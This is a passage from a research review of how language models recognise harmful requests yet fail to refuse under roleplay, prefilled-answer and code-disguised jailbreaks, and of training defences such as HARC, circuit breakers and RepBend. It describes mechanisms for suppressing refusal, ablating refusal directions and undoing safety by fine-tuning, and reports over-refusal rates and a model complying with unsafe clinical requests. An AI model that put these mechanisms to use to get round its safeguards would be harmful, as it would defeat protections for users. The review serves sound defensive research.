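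Wang and colleagues' criticism of probes also applies here. The answerable questions came from existing quiz datasets, while researchers wrote the unanswerable ones separately, so the probe may partly have learned to tell two styles of question apart. The experiment also involved no steering, so it doesn't show whether the direction affects abstention. The causal evidence is stronger for harmfulness, because adding the harmfulness direction makes models refuse. When a jailbroken model complies while that signal is still strong, something must therefore be blocking its usual effect.

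## Where is that recognition lost on the way to the answer?

To affect the answer, a harmfulness signal at the end of a request has to pass through the remaining layers, and attention has to carry it to the tokens where the reply begins. It can lose its influence on either path. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of models that skip some layers to save computation, detected harmful intent at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.946, yet the decision whether to skip one later layer could still reverse a refusal. Most of the other evidence concerns the path between tokens.

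### From the request to the start of the answer

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) follows the signal through jailbreaks that place a harmful request in a roleplay setting but leave the request in plain view. The study tested four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B) on 920 harmful requests. The models refused 41.0% to 99.4% of the requests without roleplay, depending on the model and the benchmark, and 0% to 10.4% with it, averaged over four roleplay settings.

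For each harmful request, the researchers wrote a benign counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and requested output, but without the harmful goal. The harmful-benign contrast is the difference between the average activations on the two sets. The matching limits the influence of phrasing, as in Ball and colleagues' experiments.

They measured this contrast over the tokens of the request and again over the few tokens that mark the start of the model's turn. At each place, the contrast without roleplay, $r$, serves as the reference. The contrast with roleplay, $\delta$, gets the score

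$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{\|r\|^2}$$

A score of 1 means the contrast along the reference direction is as strong as it was without roleplay, and a score of 0 means no contrast remains along that direction. Chowdhury and colleagues call the score "harmfulness retention" when it is measured at the request and "refusal transfer" when it is measured at the start of the answer.

Suppose the reference is (3, 4) at both the request and the start of the answer. If the contrast at the request is (4, 2) under roleplay, harmfulness retention is (4 × 3 + 2 × 4)/25, or 0.8. If the contrast at the start of the answer is (1, 0.5), refusal transfer is 0.2. The second contrast points the same way as the first but is a quarter as long.

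The table gives average scores over the last quarter of the layers for requests that the models refused without roleplay. It leaves out Qwen3, which refused nothing under roleplay and so had no group of requests that it kept refusing.

| Benchmark and position | Roleplay reversed the refusal | Refusal held |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| AdvBench, start of answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
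| HarmBench, request | 0.79–0.85 | 0.76–0.85 |
| HarmBench, start of answer | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

The scores at the request are almost the same whether or not the model went on to refuse. At the start of the answer, they are clearly lower when roleplay reversed the refusal. But they also fall a long way when the model still refused under roleplay, so most of the decline comes with roleplay in general, and only the rest is linked to whether the model refused.

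Part of the difference between the two positions comes from how transformers work. A model processes text from left to right, so text placed after a request can't change the activations on the request. The first tokens of the answer come after the whole prompt and can reflect all of it. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore use "safety-relay attenuation" to name a pattern in the measurements and don't claim to have found a broken link. A weaker contrast also doesn't mean that the information is gone, since a probe might still be able to read it.

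The comparison between reversed and held refusals is less exposed to this problem because both groups are measured at the same position. Some of the held-refusal groups were very small, but the difference remained when the researchers excluded groups with fewer than 20 requests and used a common reference for both. The roleplay prompts for Llama and Qwen also lacked a system message that the plain prompts had. Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

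### Restoring the refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the activations at the start of the answer affect refusal by adding back what roleplay had removed. They added $r-\delta$ to these activations at a single layer, which in the example above means adding (2, 3.5). With the best settings, Llama again refused every request for which roleplay had reversed its refusal. Qwen 2.5 refused between 71.1% and 100%, depending on the roleplay setting. Conversely, removing the reference direction from plain harmful prompts stopped up to 96.8% of refusals.

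These tests were exploratory. The researchers tested the directions on the same requests they had used to compute them, and the figures are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength. The effect also depended on the roleplay. In Qwen3, the best repair on AdvBench raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points in one setting and by 0.2 in another.

An edit can also bring back refusals without restoring any information about harm. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, studied attacks that fix the opening words of a compliant answer. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, replacing the activation at the start of the response with the average for harmful prompts brought refusals back to 100%, and so did replacing it with the average for harmless prompts. Either replacement disrupted the compliant continuation, and the model defaulted to refusing.

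Kwon got better evidence that the harm signal matters from a narrower edit. Adding only the harm direction to the response restored refusals in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same length. Disruption therefore explains some of the apparent repair, but not all of it. Chowdhury and colleagues also add a direction instead of replacing the whole activation, and comparing it with random directions would make their results easier to interpret.

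Their steering experiments were better controlled. They chose the layers and steering strengths on one set of requests and tested them on 258 others, although earlier stages of the project had already used at least 230 of those. One edit moved the activations at the start of the answer towards their average when the prompt left out the scenario, the part of the roleplay that frames the request. The researchers applied this edit to harmful requests and to their benign counterparts.

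| Model | Change in harmful answers to harmful requests | Change in refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −71.7 points | +87.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −54.5 points | +33.5 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −36.5 points | +13.9 points |
| Qwen3 14B | −13.2 points | +0.3 points |

The more harm the edit prevented in a model, the more benign requests that model refused. The edit seems to have made the models more inclined to refuse in general, as adding a refusal direction does. If it had only let them act on their recognition of harm, it should have left their responses to benign requests largely unchanged.

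### The first part of the answer

The start of the answer matters beyond its first token. Kwon added the harm direction to different parts of the response to see where it could restore a refusal. Adding it over the first half restored a refusal in 42% of cases, about as often as adding it over the whole response (41%). Adding it over the second half did so in only 6% of cases, even at double strength. This agrees with Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mainly affects the opening of an answer.

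A fixed opening to the answer comes after the request, so it can't change what the model has already computed from the request. The harm signal still had some influence on whether the model refused. With a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 prompts and answered 29, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse those that a probe scored as more harmful (AUROC 0.63 to 0.72). With the full attack, almost every prompt succeeded. The signal appears to have favoured refusal in both cases but to have been outweighed by the full attack.

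Much of what outweighed that recognition was the model's ordinary tendency to continue a text consistently. When Kwon stopped the early part of the response from attending to the fixed opening, refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens instead gave a refusal rate of 1%. In the base model, blocking attention to the opening cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. The opening therefore has a similar effect on a model that has no safety mechanism to suppress. These experiments used a very small model, though the base-model result also held at 7 billion parameters.

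The signal can also recover after the answer has begun. Chua and colleagues compared three attacks and found that one suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact, another suppressed the harmfulness signal but activated the refusal signal, and the third suppressed both. In answers produced under the first two attacks, both signals returned strongly, but too late to change the course of the answer. A model can therefore represent the harm while writing the harmful text.

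### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more chance to recognise a harmful request and refuse it. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tracked the signal through this stage. They trained a probe to tell requests that a model refused from those it answered, then scored each token by the probe's probability of refusal.

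In several poorly aligned models, the score rose during the thinking and levelled off about as high as in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which form a fixed marker that ends the thinking. The researchers call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, including Phi and the thinking version of Qwen3, had little or no cliff, and in some the score rose further towards the end.

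Yin and colleagues interpret the high scores during the thinking as recognition of harm and an intention to refuse, but the probe can't separate the two. Its refused examples were all harmful requests and its answered examples came from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harm, a coming refusal or both. The cliff might therefore be a loss of recognition or of refusal.

To find the cause of the drop, the researchers ran the probe separately on each attention head's output at the cliff. Most heads had little effect on the score, but a small number lowered it. Ablating 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. Before ablation, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek R1, had rates of 31.2% and 32.0% on one benchmark and 38.0% and 19.0% on another.

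This is good evidence that those heads influence refusal, but ablation is an imprecise test. As Yin and colleagues point out, a single activation can carry information for many tasks, so removing a head may damage unrelated abilities. Other parts of the model may also compensate for a missing head. The researchers limited the tests on generated answers to 3% of heads because ablating more could make the text collapse. The attack success rates don't show whether the models began to refuse harmless requests.

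In reasoning models, the reasoning text can itself preserve a refusal. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested this in a version of Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek R1, using 100 harmful requests that the model normally refused. They steered the model's activations away from refusal while keeping, removing or regenerating its reasoning.

| Steering away from refusal | Reasoning | Requests answered |
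|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39–43% |
| Yes | None | 70% |
| Yes | Written again under steering | 94% |
| No | Reused from the steered run | 48% |

Steering reduced refusals less when the model kept its original reasoning than when it had no reasoning. Reasoning written under steering was enough to make the unsteered model answer almost half the requests. Both the activations and the text therefore affect whether the model refuses, and changing only one of them does not fully remove refusal.

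Yin and colleagues found that cutting the thinking short led to more refusals, whereas Yang and colleagues found that removing it made steering more effective. The choice of requests probably explains much of this apparent conflict. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model's original reasoning had led it to refuse. In the models that Yin and colleagues studied, the thinking often ended in compliance. Reasoning can protect or undermine a refusal, depending on what the model writes.

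The experiment covered a single model, and the compliance rates are the highest from a range of layers. Yang and colleagues noticed that the original reasoning tended to raise ethical objections, which the steered reasoning left out. They didn't check this across all the samples or test whether removing the objections would change the answer.

### Refusing and agreeing

A refusal can also fail because something else in the model favours compliance more strongly. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues) looked for influences toward refusal and compliance in five Llama and Vicuna models under seven kinds of jailbreak. It scored each attention head by how much the head's output raised the probability of a word such as "Sorry" relative to a word such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one head contributed most to refusals and another to agreement.

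The table shows how active these two heads were on different prompts. He et al. scaled the values so that the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful prompts and the agreement head scores 1 on harmless ones.

| Prompt, in Llama 2 7B | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Harmful, no jailbreak | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Jailbreak that mainly raises agreement | 1.00 | 0.98 |
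| Jailbreak that changes both | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Jailbreak that mainly lowers refusal | 0.28 | 0.07 |

In He and colleagues' figures for this model, two of the seven attacks left the refusal head at 99.97% of its usual level and worked mainly on the agreement head, although they conclude that all the jailbreaks suppress refusal and strengthen agreement. Strengthening the refusal signal might do little against such attacks if the agreement signal can grow too.

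The researchers also trained probes to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the early layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as harmless. By the last layers, they still classified some as harmless but others as harmful. A subset of successful attacks stayed close to the harmful prompts. Across the five models, the probes' estimated probability that a prompt was safe correlated with the combined change in the two kinds of head at 0.64 to 0.79.

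This correlation doesn't show that a loss of recognition causes the change in the heads. The probes were applied to the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal more than harmfulness. Two of the three kinds of probe produced directions that correspond to words such as "Sure" and "cannot". The probe results and the change in the heads may therefore both partly reflect the model's inclination to refuse.

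Measuring the refusal signal at the last token may also miss it at its strongest. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) changed activations at different positions and layers. The changes affected refusal most in the intermediate layers, at tokens in the middle of the sequence, and their effect had weakened by the final position.

In some of He and colleagues' cases, recognition reached the answer and produced a refusal, but the model then complied anyway. The probes scored these prompts as more harmful than other successful jailbreaks with a similar change in the heads. In one case that the researchers followed token by token, the refusal head was strongly active at the beginning, and its activity faded as the answer became harmful.

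### Concern without refusal

*What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026), a small medical study, found a similar separation without any jailbreak. It tested Google's Gemma 3 27B on 20 plainly unsafe clinical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless clinical questions. The model refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other six.

The researchers used a verbalizer, a second model trained to describe activations in ordinary language, rather than a probe. Another model classified each description as expressing a safety concern, an explicit refusal or neither. While Gemma was still processing each request, the descriptions expressed safety concern for 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse and for none of the harmless ones. They also expressed concern for the harmful requests Gemma complied with, so concern did not predict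 whether it would refuse.

Refusal mostly appeared later. The descriptions included it in five of the 14 refused cases while the model was reading, and in all 14 once it was answering. They included it in none of the six cases where the model complied. Hauke and colleagues suggest that the model commits to refusing only when it starts to generate its answer. The decision may come earlier, because Chowdhury and colleagues could change the outcome by editing activations before the first word of the answer. Also, once a model is writing a refusal, descriptions of its activations will naturally include refusal.

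The study has only six cases of compliance, all in one model, so it is better as an illustration than as an estimate of how often this happens. A verbalizer can also add its own knowledge, so any concern in its description may not match what the activation contains. Still, Gemma received these requests undisguised, so a model can apparently recognize a harm and comply even when nobody is trying to suppress its refusal.

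### From an influential component to a circuit

Across different models and methods, these studies found that a signal of harm or refusal can be present before the answer without determining it. Several also found that changes around the start of the answer can decide whether the model refuses. The studies differ on the cause. The refusal signal may weaken, a signal for compliance may grow, or the preceding text may influence the answer more than both.

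To settle this, researchers would need to identify the circuit: the components that carry the harm signal, the connections between them and how they turn the signal into a refusal. Chowdhury and colleagues took some steps towards this in Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded the outputs of three attention heads on a prompt without the scenario and copied them into a run with it. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 percentage points, while refusals of benign requests rose by only 0.4. The small rise in refusals offers limited reassurance, because just 14.3% of the answers to these benign requests were useful before the intervention.

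The heads clearly matter under these conditions, but their outputs didn't produce the full effect when copied in the opposite direction, from the run with the scenario into the run without it. This raised harmful answers by only 20.5 points.

It is also unclear what the heads respond to. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Copying head outputs between these two kinds of prompt changed the answers, but so did copying them between two prompts that asked for analysis in different words. The second kind of copying changed the rate of harmful answers by 12.5 points in one case and 25 in another, so the heads may respond to wording as much as to meaning. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) addresses this problem more directly by strengthening or weakening individual heads during Zhao and colleagues'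 reply inversion task, to separate heads that help the model recognise harm from those that help it refuse.

Chowdhury and colleagues then tested whether an MLP layer acted through a group of heads in a later layer. Both affected how the model responded to another part of the roleplay. Changing the MLP reduced harmful answers by 40.6 points, changing the heads by 34.4, and changing both by 53.1. If the MLP acted through those heads, holding them at their original outputs should have weakened the effect of changing the MLP. The effect stayed the same, so the MLP must have influenced the answer by some other route. The experiments also don't establish whether any of these components act through the harmful-benign contrast that weakens at the start of the answer.

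## What happens when recognition and refusal are trained to go together?

Researchers can try to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing without identifying the complete circuit behind it. They can pick an internal signal for each and train the model until harmful requests activate both. Chua and colleagues at Microsoft did this in July 2026 with HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), the most direct test so far of coherence between recognition and refusal.

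### Four directions

HARC starts with the two directions that Zhao and colleagues had separated, harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. Chua and colleagues computed both from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, then added two more directions from the model's answers. They averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of harmless answers, refusals and harmful answers. To get harmful answers from a model that would normally refuse, they ablated its refusal direction. Up to length, the new directions are

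$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}}=\bar h_{\text{harmful}}-\bar h_{\text{harmless}},\qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}}=\bar h_{\text{refusal}}-\bar h_{\text{harmful}}$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average for one kind of answer. The second formula compares two kinds of response to harmful requests, so the topic of the request should mostly cancel out. The prompt directions have no such control. Their harmful prompts came from AdvBench and their harmless ones from a collection of ordinary conversations, which differ in style as well as in harm. Wang and colleagues had found that probes trained on this kind of contrast can learn the style.

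HARC trains the layers where the directions for harmfulness and refusal are far apart, but each concept's direction in the prompt is still close to its direction in the answer. These were layers 25 to 28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

In Llama, giving the model a persona suppressed only the refusal signal, rewriting the request suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and disguising the request as code suppressed both. The signals that returned during the answer were weaker under the code attack than under the other two.

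Chua and colleagues' plot probably overstates how strongly the model recognises harm while answering, because it shows each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked. But the result gave them a reason to train on the answer as well as the prompt, since a signal missing from the prompt may appear in the answer.

### A loss that raises both signals

Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the corresponding figure for refusal at the end of the prompt. For a harmful prompt, HARC's loss is

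$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,0.5-p_{\text{ref}})$$

This is a hinge loss, so each term falls to zero once its signal reaches 0.5 and stays there above that. For a harmless prompt, the loss is $\max(0,p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,p_{\text{ref}})$, which penalises any positive signal. The same formulas apply to the answer, with the answer's own directions. Some invented values show how the loss behaves.

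| Prompt | $p_{\text{harm}}$ | $p_{\text{ref}}$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, harm signal only | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Harmful, refusal signal only | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 |
| Harmful, both signals weak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Harmless | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.2 + 0 = 0.2 |

Despite the method's name, this loss doesn't make one signal depend on the other. In the first row, the refusal term is 0.4, and it would still be 0.4 if the harmfulness signal disappeared. The refusal signal rises because the researchers labelled the prompt harmful, whether or not the model represents it as harmful.

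A loss that directly enforced coherence between recognition and refusal would need a term containing both signals, such as $\max(0,\,p_{\text{harm}}-p_{\text{ref}})$. This term is 0.5 for the first prompt, which the model recognises as harmful without a matching refusal signal, and zero for the other two harmful prompts. But a model could also reduce the term by lowering its harmfulness signal. HARC avoids this by raising the harmfulness signal as well. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their training enforces coupling only "indirectly".

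Two further terms act on the model's output. The first trains the model to refuse each harmful prompt in writing, as in ordinary safety fine-tuning. The second, weighted ten times as heavily, is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's. Training changes only a set of added weights, about 1% of the size of Llama 8B.

The directions can become outdated as the model changes, so HARC recomputes them every 200 training steps and blends the new versions with the old. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* shows the risk of not updating, using models without a working refusal mechanism trained against a harmfulness probe. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to shift their activations across its boundary while still encoding harm and giving mostly harmful answers. Retraining the probe during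 training substantially reduced harmful answers. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) connects this risk to Goodhart's law, under which a measure can stop being reliable once it becomes a target.

### What HARC achieved

Chua and colleagues tested four attacks with 100 harmful requests each. Their "attack success rate" is the average severity of the answers, not the share of attempts that succeed. A judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, and they rescale the mean so that 0 is the safest result and 1 the most harmful. A result of 0.430, for example, means an average score of 2.72. That average could come from a minority of fully harmful answers or from many mildly harmful ones.

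The table compares HARC with the other methods in the paper's experiments. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests refused on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

| Method | Llama 8B, attack score | Llama 8B, over-refusal | Qwen 7B, attack score | Qwen 7B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Plain refusal training | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
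| DPO | 0.067 | 48.8% | 0.324 | 16.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 11.3% | 0.509 | 5.7% |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 87.8% | 0.019 | 100% |
| Conditional steering | 0.355 | 28.3% | 0.589 | 12.6% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |

HARC reduced the attack score by almost 80% in both models, which also refused fewer harmless XSTest prompts. Average performance on five capability tests hardly changed, going from 0.668 to 0.670 for Llama and from 0.714 to 0.717 for Qwen. Training with three random seeds gave similar results.

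The method also worked on larger models. The attack score fell from 0.618 to 0.064 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 for Qwen 2.5 72B. This time, over-refusal increased somewhat. On a second test, CoCoNot, the refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen.

Further safety training did not always help. Adding DPO after HARC lowered the small Llama model's attack score to 0.015 but raised Qwen's from 0.133 to 0.260.

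Results from Llama and Qwen may also not hold for other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal tracked harm in two of four models and broader moral content in a third, while the result for the fourth was unclear. A harmfulness direction may be the wrong signal to strengthen in a model whose refusals depend on something broader.

### How much of the gain comes from coupling?

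Plain refusal training used the same data as HARC but only trained the model to produce the right text. It achieved about 81% of HARC's reduction in the attack score for Llama and 75% for Qwen. Most of the improvement on these attacks therefore did not require using the model's internal signals.

Its main drawback was over-refusal, which more than doubled in Llama and almost quadrupled in Qwen. Repetitive training data may be partly responsible. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning on unsafe prompts paired with standard refusal templates often makes models decline harmless requests.

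But HARC adds both the KL penalty and the coupling losses to plain refusal training. Chua and colleagues separated their effects by adding one part at a time. The attack scores in the next table cover only three of the four attacks, so they are not directly comparable with those above.

| Training | Llama 8B, attack score | Llama 8B, over-refusal | Qwen 7B, attack score | Qwen 7B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
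| None | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusal text | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
| Refusal text and KL penalty | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| The same, with prompt coupling | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| The same, with answer coupling | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

The fairest baseline is the model trained on refusal text with the KL penalty. Compared with this model, HARC's coupling losses cut the attack score from 0.233 to 0.120 in Llama and from 0.400 to 0.173 in Qwen. This is about 30% of the total reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen. The coupling losses therefore contribute substantially, but comparing HARC with the original model would greatly overstate their effect. The KL penalty was mainly responsible for bringing over-refusal back down.

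Coupling both the prompt and the answer did not make the models more robust than coupling only one of them. In Qwen, prompt coupling alone resisted the attacks better than full HARC. The full version's advantage was that it refused fewer harmless requests. The lack of added robustness is a little surprising, because Chua and colleagues added answer coupling to catch attacks that hide harm in the prompt.

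Even the gain from the coupling losses may not come from the link between harmfulness and refusal, because training any internal direction alongside the output could have some effect. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) trained three Qwen3.5 models with a direction chosen to reduce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Random directions sometimes improved refusal at least as much as the chosen one. HARC's experiments didn't test random directions, so they can't rule out a similar explanation.

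Chua and colleagues also report that the harmfulness and refusal directions became much more similar in the trained layers. This shows that the training changed the model's geometry, but not that refusal now depends on recognition. Kwon at first took a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction as a sign that refusal responds to something other than harm. A better test, which varied harmful content and alarming words independently, contradicted that interpretation. The refusal rate for harmful prompts stayed at 100% after the alarming words were removed. If refusal can depend on harm when the directions are nearly perpendicular, the angle between them is a poor measure of dependence. A more direct test of HARC would be to remove the harmfulness signal from a trained model and see whether it stops refusing.

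### Disrupting the harmful answer instead

Circuit breakers and RepBend, two older methods in the comparison, also train a model's internal state. They mainly target the process that produces harmful text, so they rely less on the model recognising a harmful request.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that refusal training leaves harmful internal states within reach once an attacker gets past the refusal. Their method feeds harmful answers to the original model and the model in training, and minimises

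$$\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{original}},h_{\text{new}})\big)$$

at chosen layers. If the original activation is (3, 4), the loss is 1 when the new activation is the same and 0 when it is perpendicular, as at (−4, 3). A second term keeps activations on ordinary conversations, and on refusals for models that already refuse, close to the originals. The researchers often removed the harmful request from the training example and kept only the answer. The model therefore learns to break off harmful text whatever prompt led to it, and may produce nonsense instead of a refusal.

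In the original tests on Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers cut the average attack success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% over ten conditions, one of them without a jailbreak. Scores on a conversation benchmark barely changed. When Chua and colleagues retrained circuit breakers on newer models, the method still worked well on Llama but lowered Qwen's attack score only from 0.632 to 0.509, even with stronger and longer training.

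Zou and colleagues also tried linking refusal to recognition more directly. They ran a harmfulness probe on every token of the answer, and the system stopped and refused whenever the probe detected harm. They set the threshold so that false alarms were about as common as with circuit breakers. For Llama, the average attack success rate over five conditions fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe and 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 80.6% to 19.0% and 14.3% with the same two probes, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. The attacks that still succeeded produced harmful answers that the probe missed, even though none of the attackers had tried to deceive it.

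*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents RepBend, a training method that pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from the original model's and keeps its activations on safe text close to the original's. It also makes the activations on different unsafe prompts resemble each other, so that the model responds to them consistently. When the researchers forced a trained model to begin a harmful answer, it continued with random tokens.

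The two sets of results for RepBend conflict. In Yousefpour and colleagues' tests, RepBend cut the average attack success rate against Llama 3 8B from 34.0% to 3.1%, and the model still answered 84.1% of XSTest's harmless prompts. In Chua and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 87.8% of those harmless prompts after RepBend training, and Qwen refused all of them. The trained Qwen model also followed only 0.4% of the instructions on an instruction-following test, although its score on multiple-choice questions was unchanged.

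The training seems to have broken Qwen's ability to write useful answers, not just made it cautious. Chua and colleagues use a judge that also counts off-topic or empty answers as refusals. They had to write their own version of the training code because the original was incompatible with their software, and Yousefpour and colleagues say the method can be sensitive to its settings. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against RepBend itself. But it shows that a low attack score can be misleading, because RepBend has the best score of any method on Qwen in that comparison.

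### Complying while the refusal signal is active

One of Chua and colleagues' measurements is hard to reconcile with the idea behind HARC. They expect activity along either direction to trigger refusal after training. But in the original Llama model, the rewriting attack worked even though the refusal direction was already active at the end of the prompt. In the original Qwen model, both signals were moderate to high under this attack, which scored 0.748, the highest of the four.

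The refusal signal may have been present but too weak. HARC could help in that case, because it trains the signal up to a fixed level. Or the signal may have been strong enough to refuse a plain request, but something else in the model pushed harder toward compliance. He et al. found jailbreaks of this kind, which worked mainly by activating an agreement head. Strengthening refusal would then help only until an attacker found a way to strengthen agreement further.

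A third possibility is that the direction accompanies refusal at these layers without controlling it. HARC chooses its layers by the angles between directions, not by testing where steering changes the model's behaviour. Arditi and colleagues ran that test, and their selection method excludes the last fifth of the layers. Three of the four layers that HARC trained in Llama are in that last fifth.

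HARC stopped most rewriting attacks, cutting Llama's score from 0.470 to 0.060. But plain refusal training cut it to 0.047, so this result doesn't show that raising the refusal signal caused the drop. The two methods were also close in Qwen, at 0.140 for HARC and 0.157 for plain refusal training.

### Requests disguised as code

HARC was much less effective against requests disguised as code. The attack score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama 8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen 7B. Plain refusal training made both models more vulnerable to this attack, so the coupling losses helped by comparison. After HARC training, the two models' activations on these prompts still grouped with those on harmless prompts. The score fell further in the larger models, from 0.688 to 0.242 for Llama and from 0.632 to 0.438 for Qwen.

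Chua and colleagues attribute this to the loss itself. They say that it can only amplify a signal that already exists, because its gradient shrinks when an activation has little component along the directions. The mathematics of cosine similarity doesn't support this. For an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the gradient with respect to $h$ has length

$$\frac{\sqrt{1-\cos^2(h,v)}}{\|h\|}$$

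For a given $\|h\|$, the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is largest when the cosine is zero and only 60% as large when the cosine is 0.8. If the training data had included code-disguised requests labelled as harmful, their gradients would have been large.

The training data is a more likely explanation. It contained none of the attack prompts used in the tests, so HARC could stop an attack only if its training on other harmful requests generalized to it. The training did generalize to requests that the model still represented much like plain harmful ones, but less well to those disguised as code. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks when computing the directions, and training on them would probably help too.

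More data is the right remedy only if the disguise weakens the model's representation of harm. If the representation survives but later layers fail to use it, the later processing needs repair. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that refusal rates can't distinguish these two cases for encoded prompts, and the paper's own attempt to do so with a probe was withdrawn. HARC's measurements suggest that the disguise weakens the representation while the model reads the prompt. Some of the signal returns during the answer, and in Llama, answer coupling alone gave a lower score on code-disguised requests (0.220) than prompt coupling alone (0.270). Full HARC, which includes the answer-coupling loss, only reached 0.290.

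### Undoing the training and adapting to it

An attacker who can change the model's weights can easily reverse HARC. After fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples, Llama was as vulnerable as it had been before HARC, while circuit breakers still gave some protection until about 400. Chua and colleagues think HARC is easy to reverse because it changes only a small part of the model's internal state, which is also why it preserves the model's other abilities. They designed HARC to resist attackers who can only write prompts, so this weakness limits where it would be useful but doesn't mean it fails at its intended task.

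The lack of adaptive attacks is more serious. The test prompts came from sets that the attacks' developers had already released, so nobody had written them to target HARC.

Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a Mistral 7B model through training that repeatedly generated new attacks and taught the model to refuse them. Early on, a fixed set of attacks never succeeded, but the model also refused every safe prompt in XSTest. By step 500, it refused only 22.8% of the safe prompts, but the fixed attacks succeeded 25.0% of the time. New attacks generated against that version succeeded 61.3% of the time.

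## What happens when a model is trained to treat plain and disguised requests alike?

Training for consistency across prompts requires only a model that already responds well to plain requests. It doesn't require finding internal directions for harmfulness and refusal, which Chua and colleagues had to do to train HARC.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (October 2025), Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared consistency training on outputs with consistency training on activations. They studied sycophancy alongside jailbreaks because in both cases a model responds well to a plain prompt but badly when someone adds text that should make no difference.

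### Matching the answer

Output consistency training minimises the loss

$$L=-\log p(y_{\text{plain}}\mid x_{\text{disguised}})$$

where $y_{\text{plain}}$ is the model's own recorded answer to the plain prompt and $x_{\text{disguised}}$ is the disguised prompt.

Irpan and colleagues give an example from arithmetic. The model answers "4" when asked what 2 + 2 is, and that answer is recorded as the training target. The altered prompt adds that a math expert usually answers 5. If the model now gives "4" a probability of only 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training that raises the probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to about 0.11. For a harmful request, the recorded answer is a refusal, so training makes that refusal more probable when the request is disguised.

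Because the answers come from the model itself, they reflect its current abilities and its developers' current rules. Training on an older model's answers can make a model less capable. After sycophancy training on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on MMLU fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When it was trained on its own answers, its score fell only to 89.1%.

### Matching the activations

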